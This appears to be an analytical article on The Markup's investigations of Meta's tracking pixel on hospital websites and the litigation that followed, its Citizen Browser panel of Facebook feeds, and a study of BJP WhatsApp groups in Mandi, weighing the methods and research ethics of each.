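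The first major finding came in April 2022, when Mattu and the reporter Colin Lecher revealed that the US Department of Education's online student aid form was sending applicants' personal data to Facebook. The department turned this off after The Markup contacted it, as Angwin recounted in The Markup's *Facebook's Pervasive Pixel* (2022).

### The hospital investigation

On June 16, 2022, Todd Feathers, Simon Fondrie-Teitler, Angie Waller and Mattu published *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* in The Markup. They had tested the websites of *Newsweek*'s top 100 hospitals in America by clicking the buttons for scheduling an appointment. On 33 of the sites, the click caused the pixel to send Facebook a packet of data along with the computer's IP address, which can often be traced to a person or household.

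The packet from University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center contained a doctor's name and the search term the reporters had used to find her, "pregnancy termination". Froedtert Hospital in Wisconsin sent a doctor's name and the condition the reporters had picked from a menu, Alzheimer's. Scripps Memorial Hospital's site also sent the patient's name, email address and phone number from the booking form. These details were hashed, but the reporters recovered most of their test details with a free online tool.

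The team also found the pixel inside the password-protected patient portals of seven health systems. Volunteers' records showed that it sent real patients' data from five of them, including medication names, descriptions of allergic reactions and details of upcoming appointments. After one volunteer's data came from the portal of Novant Health in North Carolina, the reporters opened their own account there. They found that the pixel also sent the dosage of a medication and their answer to a question about sexual orientation.

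Angwin later wrote that nobody would have known about the data sharing without the volunteers. That is plausible for the portals, but anyone with the right software could have tested the public booking pages.

The 33 hospitals reported more than 26 million admissions and outpatient visits in 2020, a figure that indicates their size but not how many people's data reached Facebook. The 33 percent cannot be applied to all American hospitals because the team tested hospitals from a ranking of prominent ones. Five days later, The Markup's follow-up, *This Children's Hospital Network Was Giving Kids' Information to Facebook* (2022), found that the Nemours network's site sent details of the doctor and specialty to Facebook and, in some cases, the child's full name.

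The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally bars hospitals from sharing identifiable health information with outside companies without the patient's consent or a special contract. The Markup found no evidence of either. David Holtzman, a former privacy adviser at the office that enforces the law, thought a violation was "quite likely" but would not say it was certain.

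Most of the hospitals gave no explanation. Northwestern Memorial in Chicago said it had vetted the code. Houston Methodist, whose site had sent the search term "Home abortion", gave the fullest defense. Its spokesperson argued that a click doesn't prove someone booked an appointment, and that people often search on behalf of a relative. This is a good reason not to treat a click as a diagnosis, but a search like that can be damaging no matter who it was for. Houston Methodist removed the pixel several days later.

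Meta did not answer the reporters' questions but pointed to a filter meant to remove sensitive health data before its advertising systems store it. New York investigators had reported in February 2021 that Meta told them the filter was "not yet operating with complete accuracy". The Markup and Reveal, another newsroom, had also found in a joint investigation that the filter failed to block information about appointments at crisis pregnancy centers. But The Markup could not find out whether Meta had filtered the hospital data or used it for advertising.

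### Direct effects and later cases

The clearest effect of the reporting was that hospitals removed the pixel. Froedtert did so after reviewing the findings. By the day before publication, six other hospitals had taken it off their booking pages, and at least five of the seven health systems had taken it out of their portals. Duke Health removed it on the day the story appeared and cited the story as the reason. In August 2022 Novant notified 1.3 million patients that Facebook might have received their data. The Markup had questioned Novant about the pixel about two months earlier, so the reporting very probably prompted the notices.

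The lawsuits are harder to attribute to the investigation. A patient sued Meta in federal court in California the day after publication (Straube, 2022). But the complaint counted at least 664 hospital systems or provider sites that had sent patient data to Facebook, according to POZ's *Hospital Patient Data Secretly Sent to Facebook, Alleges Lawsuit*, and lawyers could hardly have compiled that count in a day. Patients had also sued over trackers before the investigation. A court dismissed one such case in 2017, and Mass General Brigham settled another for $18.4 million in January 2022, without admitting wrongdoing.

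Some later actions are more clearly connected to the reporting. Pixel Hunt later covered pharmacies and tax-preparation companies, and by September 2023, according to Lecher, new suits against Rite Aid and Meta had cited the series. The Federal Trade Commission had also sent warning letters to the tax companies The Markup had written about.

The US health department issued guidance that HIPAA could apply to tracking even on hospitals' public web pages. Hospital groups sued, and in June 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas granted their motion in part in its *Opinion & Order* (2024). The judge held that the department had exceeded its authority by treating data about searches on a public website as identifiable health information, according to NetSec.news' *Court Ruling Changes OCR's Website Tracking Technology Guidance*. The ruling probably weakens the HIPAA case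 against the 33 booking pages more than the case against the portals, where patients had logged in.

Houston Methodist defeated a wiretapping suit over its use of the Meta pixel in September 2025. Federal law generally lets a party to a communication share it with an outsider unless the purpose is to commit a crime or other wrong, and the court found that the hospital had not intended to violate HIPAA. Two advertising agencies had told the hospital the pixel was safe, and a Markup journalist raised the possible violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Hospital Cleared of Wiretap Liability Over Meta Pixel* (2025). The ruling noted that a third of the top 100 hospitals had used the pixel, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. That figure matches The Markup's count, and in court it made the hospital's conduct look ordinary. A hospital that kept the pixel after such a warning would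 find it harder to argue that it had good intentions.

Other hospitals and clinics have had mixed results in court. In July 2026, a California appeals court sided with patients seeking to sue Adventist Health as a class, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software* (2026). Law360's *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row* reported that a federal judge refused to certify a class against Planned Parenthood, calling the plaintiffs' attempt to provide common evidence "speculation and conjecture".

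Meta has already lost one trial over health data, in a case about the Flo app that did not arise from the hospital story. Grande (2025) reported in *Meta Loses Bid To Overturn Verdict In Flo Privacy Class Action* that the judge let the jury's verdict stand.

The California suit, filed the day after the hospital story ran, became *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*. In December 2022 Judge William Orrick declined to order Meta to stop collecting the data while the case continued. Meta argued at a 2023 hearing that web developers were responsible for what they sent, according to Courthouse News. HIPAA Journal reported that Orrick nevertheless let the wiretap claims proceed, finding that the plaintiffs had made a sufficient case that Meta did too little to keep out sensitive health data.

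In March 2026, another judge in the same federal district denied class certification in a lawsuit over pixels on tax-filing websites. Gibson Dunn (2026), which represented Meta, stressed that Meta's terms forbid websites from sending sensitive information. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, advised companies facing similar suits to make plaintiffs prove standing, meaning an injury that entitles them to sue, before a court certifies a class.

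The healthcare plaintiffs cleared that stage on October 30, 2026, when the court certified four classes of Facebook users, covering the period since June 2018. *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action* (Richards, 2026) lists groups whose button clicks, health information or prescription details reached Meta, and one whose devices received Meta's cookies or ran its code. The plaintiffs allege that the pixel's default settings sent Meta protected health information for most of that time, and that Meta never told providers to change them. Meta still says providers control how they install and configure the pixel, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026). The certification lets the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in those classes, but the court has yet to decide whether Meta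 broke the law.

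## Citizen Browser and WhatsApp Watch: collecting what users are shown

Facebook assembles a separate feed for each account, and only members of a WhatsApp group can read its posts. Investigators therefore need access through users or group members, whereas they can open a hospital's booking page themselves and see much the same page as a patient. For Citizen Browser, The Markup paid Facebook users to share what the site showed them. For the most detailed study in WhatsApp Watch, the Digital Witness Lab relied on a journalist who had joined the groups.

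### How Citizen Browser worked

Julia Angwin had tried something similar at ProPublica, with a tool that collected the political ads Facebook showed to people who installed it. It picked up almost no conservative ads because those people were ProPublica readers. At The Markup, she decided to recruit participants through a survey firm and pay them, which cost at least a quarter of a million dollars, she said in a January 2021 discussion published by The Markup.

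The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* explains Citizen Browser's design. Panelists installed an application on a Mac or Windows computer and logged in to Facebook once, through a browser the application controlled. One to three times a day, the application opened their Facebook home page and the pages where Facebook recommends groups and other pages to follow. It saved and uploaded each page's code and a screenshot. It did not track what panelists clicked or read.

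Panelists' feeds included posts from friends who had not agreed to take part, so software removed names, photos, comments, friend requests and other identifiers before anyone at The Markup saw the data. The remaining data was mostly public links and recommendations, which the team could compare with each panelist's age, race, location and vote. The system blocked access to the raw files and deleted them after a month. A few employees could change the access rule, but the system logged any change. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed the code and the servers in December 2020.

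### Who joined the panel

In October 2020, The Markup (2020) promised a nationally representative panel that would yield "statistically valid samples" of Americans, but it didn't achieve this. About 95 percent of the people it approached did not complete registration, many of them because they didn't trust an outsider's software on their computer. In December 2020, 61 percent of the panel had voted for Joe Biden and 28 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 51 and 47 percent of the popular vote. Only 6 percent of panelists were Hispanic or Latino, compared with 16 percent of the population. The application also excluded anyone who used the internet only on a phone.

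Statisticians can give extra weight to an underrepresented group, but this works only if the Trump voters who joined resembled those who refused. With so many refusals, nobody could check whether they did. Angwin described the project more modestly than the announcement did, comparing it to interviewing a thousand people in a diner instead of three.

The panel's size changed as people dropped out and The Markup recruited others, and The Markup did not always count panelists the same way in its stories.

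| Period | Panelists |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | 1,200 planned |
| December 2020 and January 2021 | 775 sharing data on an average day |
| Mid-January 2021 | More than 2,200 in total |
| February to June 2021 | 2,315 |
| July to September 2021 | 1,315 |
| First week of January 2022 | 406 Biden voters and 147 Trump voters |

Collection ended in June 2022, according to The Markup's *Split Screen* (2021), an online display of the data.

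### Political groups after a promise to stop

Before the 2020 election, Facebook said it had stopped recommending political groups, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress so under oath. Data from even an unrepresentative panel of users could show that Facebook was still recommending them.

The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) reported that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists in December were political. The recommendations continued in January, after Facebook repeated its promise to stop them on January 11. Almost a quarter of the top 100 groups for Trump voters were political, compared with 15 percent for Biden voters. A chart heading in the story presents the figure for Trump voters as the share of those voters who received such recommendations, which is a different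 quantity. Facebook recommended one group, "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", to 19 percent of the Trump voters on the panel. The group's administrator had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol".

Facebook replied that it had a clear policy against such recommendations and was investigating why they had happened. The panel's data did not show why, but The Markup found that panelists' friends seldom belonged to the political groups Facebook recommended to the panelists, so friends' memberships were probably not the main reason.

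The explanation came from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to Congress. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), employees began investigating on the day the story ran. They found that Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but its recommendation systems sometimes used copies that were a day or two old. Facebook also judged a group by its last seven days of content, so a group that posted nothing political for a week came off the list and could be recommended again. This turnover accounted for almost 90 percent of the times users saw political groups recommended. Although the seven-day rule was a choice, the documents point to a badly designed filter more than to a deliberate breach of the promise.

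Facebook's recommendations of political groups became less common but did not stop. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reported that just under a third of panelists received at least one recommendation for a group supporting a politician or party between February and June 2021. Facebook answered that more than 75 percent of these groups had gone to only one panelist, and that they made up 0.2 percent of all the groups it had recommended to the panel. Both sides' figures can be right, because Facebook had recommended more than 460,000 groups, and 0.2 percent of that is around 900, enough to reach many people even if each group reached only one. Only one of the top 100 groups was now political, down from 12. The January story very probably contributed to that drop, given how quickly Facebook's staff responded to it.

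### Different news about the Capitol riot

The Markup's *Biden and Trump Voters Were Exposed to Radically Different Coverage* (2021) searched panelists' feeds from January 5 to 8, 2021, for posts about the attack on the Capitol. The feeds of 348 Biden voters and 95 Trump voters contained 747 different links, of which 35, about 5 percent, appeared in both groups. Biden voters saw more from outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and Trump voters saw more from *The Daily Wire* and *Breitbart*.

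The 5 percent figure probably exaggerates the divide. Many of the links reached only one or two panelists, and a link that reached one person cannot appear in both groups. Two groups of the same sizes drawn at random from the panel would also have had many links they didn't share, and the story does not include that comparison. The difference in outlets is better evidence of a divide. *The Daily Wire* was a popular source among the Trump voters, but the reporters found a link to it in only one Biden voter's feed.

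Facebook's spokesperson, Kevin McAlister, said it "should not be surprising" that people with different politics saw different news sources, as they do on television and radio. He accepted the pattern but denied that Facebook was to blame. The panel data can't settle whether it was. *Breitbart* might appear in someone's feed because they follow its page, because a page they follow shared the story, or because Facebook ranked the post above others. To measure the effect of the ranking, an investigator would also need to know which posts Facebook could have shown but didn't.

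The Markup's *One Year After the Capitol Riot* (2022) claimed that little had changed. In the week before the anniversary, 98 of the 406 Biden voters (24 percent) and 27 of the 147 Trump voters (18 percent) had seen news stories that mentioned January 6 or the Capitol. In groups of this size, that gap could easily be due to chance. The stories differed in slant, but the most common one among Biden voters had reached only six people.

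### Counting people or counting views

Facebook's quarterly report on the most widely viewed content in its US feeds ranks websites by reach, the number of people who saw at least one link to the site. The Markup's *Facebook Isn’t Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) ranked them by impressions, the number of times links appeared, using panel data from July to September 2021. By that measure, *The Western Journal*, a conservative site, rose from 209th place to 13th, and *The Daily Wire* from 144th to 9th. Articles from the right-wing site Newsmax appeared 1,065 times in the feed of one woman in New Mexico, who would count only once in a ranking by reach.

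An impression here is one recording of a post in a person's feed, whether or not the person looked at it. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) explains that the application recorded roughly the top 40 posts each time it opened a feed, on average 2.6 times a day, and counted a post again if it was still there the next time. In one man's feed, 245 different links to the satirical site The Onion produced more than 500 impressions. The woman in New Mexico may therefore have received far fewer than 1,065 different articles.

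The Markup checked the panel by ranking sites by reach, as Facebook had done. Nineteen of the 20 sites on Facebook's list were in the panel's top 39. The exception was PayPal, which The Markup thought people had shared in private posts that the application did not collect. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Markup called that very strong, but it is closer to moderate. The check also provides little evidence about the impressions ranking, where a few people with very repetitive feeds can push a site up many places. On the other hand, the panel had too few Trump voters, which should have made conservative sites look less popular than they were.

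Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not dispute the analysis. It said its report aimed to show what most people see, "not the content that is posted most frequently". But The Markup had counted how often Facebook displayed links, not how often people posted them. Reach, the number of people who see a source, is a reasonable measure, but it doesn't show whether some people see the same source over and over.

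### Facebook's changes to its code

In early September 2021, the panel began sending in less data. The Markup found that Facebook was adding junk text to ARIA tags, the labels that screen readers use to read a page aloud to people with impaired vision. Citizen Browser's software used the same tags to find the names and other details it had to remove, which is probably why the change disrupted it. In The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021), Facebook denied changing its code to block research projects.

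The change also broke Ad Observer, a browser extension from New York University that collects political ads. Laura Edelson, who led that project, said it stopped working for a week, according to Engadget's *Researchers say Facebook is interfering with their tools to study News Feed*. But ad blockers also malfunctioned at about the same time, so Facebook may have been trying to protect its advertising.

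Facebook had also opposed the NYU project openly. Before the 2020 election, it sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter arguing that its terms did not allow users to consent to such a project. In August 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts. Ethan Zuckerman, who moderated Angwin's discussion, thought the company had some reason for caution after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users through an academic's app. But he didn't think Facebook should be able to veto a project whose users had explicitly agreed to it. The argument about consent is stronger for users' friends, and Citizen Browser addressed that by removing their details.

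### Access to platform data in 2025 and 2026

Facebook has offered researchers its own data, but the data has not always been reliable. It gave incomplete data to academics in the Social Science One program, and a professor discovered the error by comparing the data with Facebook's public report on widely viewed content. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, which showed how much engagement public posts received, and replaced it with a content library, according to Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

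Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* describes the EU's Digital Services Act as the only law that requires platforms to give researchers access to data. Researchers may request publicly accessible data to study risks to society if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. To request internal data, they must also become "vetted researchers", which requires affiliation with a research institution, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). A newsroom like The Markup would probably need a university partner to get internal data, while a university lab like the one Mattu led at Princeton is better placed to qualify.

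The second route opened in October 2025 and has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and received a rejection on February 19, 2026. Regulators found that the application failed five of seven requirements, including proof of vetted status, as the team recounted in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). By May 19, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

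The Commission has been more forceful about public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and X appealed in February, according to TooLongDidntRead's copy of the article that Slashdot summarized. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that, under the decision, a platform cannot use its contract terms to ban researchers from scraping (collecting public data with software). If the decision survives the appeal, it would weaken the kind of argument Facebook used against NYU. But it covers publicly accessible data and research on risks in the EU, so it might not protect a panel that records personalized feeds.

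Meta's position is less settled. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta made binding commitments on November 30, 2026, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes only changes to how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

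### WhatsApp groups in Mandi

Srishti Jaswal and the lab studied how India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) used WhatsApp before the 2024 election, for a story in the news site Rest of World. WhatsApp has no public list of its groups, so nobody outside the company can draw a random sample of them. Jaswal, a journalist living in Mandi, a northern Indian town of about 26,000 people, used public links and invitations from administrators to join groups that people were promoting locally.

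The lab analyzed 8,169 messages from 20 groups, sent between January 8 and February 3, 2024. In the middle of this period, on January 22, Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened a Hindu temple in Ayodhya on the site of a mosque that a mob had destroyed in 1992. The Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) gives the average number of messages a day across each kind of group:

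| Kind of group | Groups | January 14–20 | January 21–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly run by the BJP | 10 | 124 | 234 |
| Run by party workers without a party label | 5 | 129 | 255 |
| Community | 5 | 62 | 72 |

Traffic almost doubled in the party's groups, labeled or not, and rose about 16 percent in the community groups. The unlabeled groups are the most revealing part of the study because members could easily mistake campaign messages there for their neighbors' views.

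The rise alone doesn't prove the party organized it, since its supporters had an obvious reason to celebrate. Better evidence came from interviews with insiders, who explained the pattern in the message data, as insiders had with Facebook's political groups. A BJP official who ran the party's social media in the state told Rest of World that the national office sent material every day and that "eighty percent of things are planned". A local party leader said workers used the unlabeled groups for content they considered unsuitable for official groups, including misinformation and hate speech, according to Rest of World's story, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

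To find out what was spreading, the lab selected the 751 messages that people had forwarded at least twice. It could not retrieve the images or other media for 38 of them. Two researchers labeled each of the remaining 713 by hand, and a third reviewed disagreements and difficult cases. About 36 percent concerned the temple, and 14 percent of those expressed hostility toward Muslims, compared with 5 percent of the other messages. The lab also tried to label disinformation, but left that label out of its analysis because the researchers didn't have time to check many of the claims.

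Mandi is a convenience sample, and all the party groups in it belonged to the BJP. Jaswal looked for groups run by other parties but found none, or none that were popular. The study therefore can't show whether the opposition used the same methods, how much of Mandi's WhatsApp traffic came from the BJP, or what people said in private chats. The researchers found no temple messages that criticized the BJP or supported its main rival, Congress, but BJP workers ran 15 of the 20 groups. The lab also couldn't tell how many members read the messages or whether any members changed their vote.

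*Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (2024), a separate study of a village, makes it less likely that Jaswal's choice of groups created the whole pattern. It found that about 20 percent of viral content there openly supported the BJP, although the researchers had not tried to sample the party's supporters. In Mandi, the lab labeled only 12 percent of the forwarded messages as pro-BJP, even though its sample leaned toward the party. The percentages are hard to compare because the two studies may have defined pro-BJP content differently.

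The lab's earlier work on the YouTube video that contributed to hostility toward Gauri Lankesh did not need access to closed groups. Tracing a video's spread can show who promoted it, but not how much it influenced any one viewer.

### When a WhatsApp group counts as public

Citizen Browser's panelists agreed to share their feeds and were paid for it, but most people in the Mandi groups had no such choice. The lab treated a group as public if it had at least six members and existed to broadcast messages to a community or discuss public events. It excluded groups of friends, relatives, former classmates and colleagues, and it removed members' phone numbers and display names from the messages it studied.

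The best argument for this rule is that campaigns could otherwise decide who scrutinizes them. Closed networks let them avoid regulators and reporters, as the Columbia Journalism Review argued after India's 2019 election. Asking every member of a 1,500-person group for permission would be impractical, and it would warn the party workers who ran the group. Members can also hardly expect much privacy in a group that strangers can join through a public link.

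The weakest part of the rule is its six-member threshold. A group of seven neighbors discussing a local protest could meet both conditions and still reasonably expect that no researcher was reading their messages. The lab didn't need such a low threshold in Mandi, where the smallest group had 32 members. A minimum of 30 would have kept every group in the study and made the rule easier to defend.

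Removing names also protects people only partly. A face or a voice can identify someone without a phone number, and 648 of the 713 labeled messages contained images, video, audio or documents. Citizen Browser discarded photos for this reason, but the Mandi researchers had to look at the media to label it. The redaction also applied only to the lab's data, not to the reporting. Rest of World telephoned one anonymous account holder, who admitted to sharing mostly untrue material. The call was justified because the person was spreading political falsehoods to hundreds of people, but it shows that members of these groups relied on the journalists' judgment, as well as the software, to protect them.
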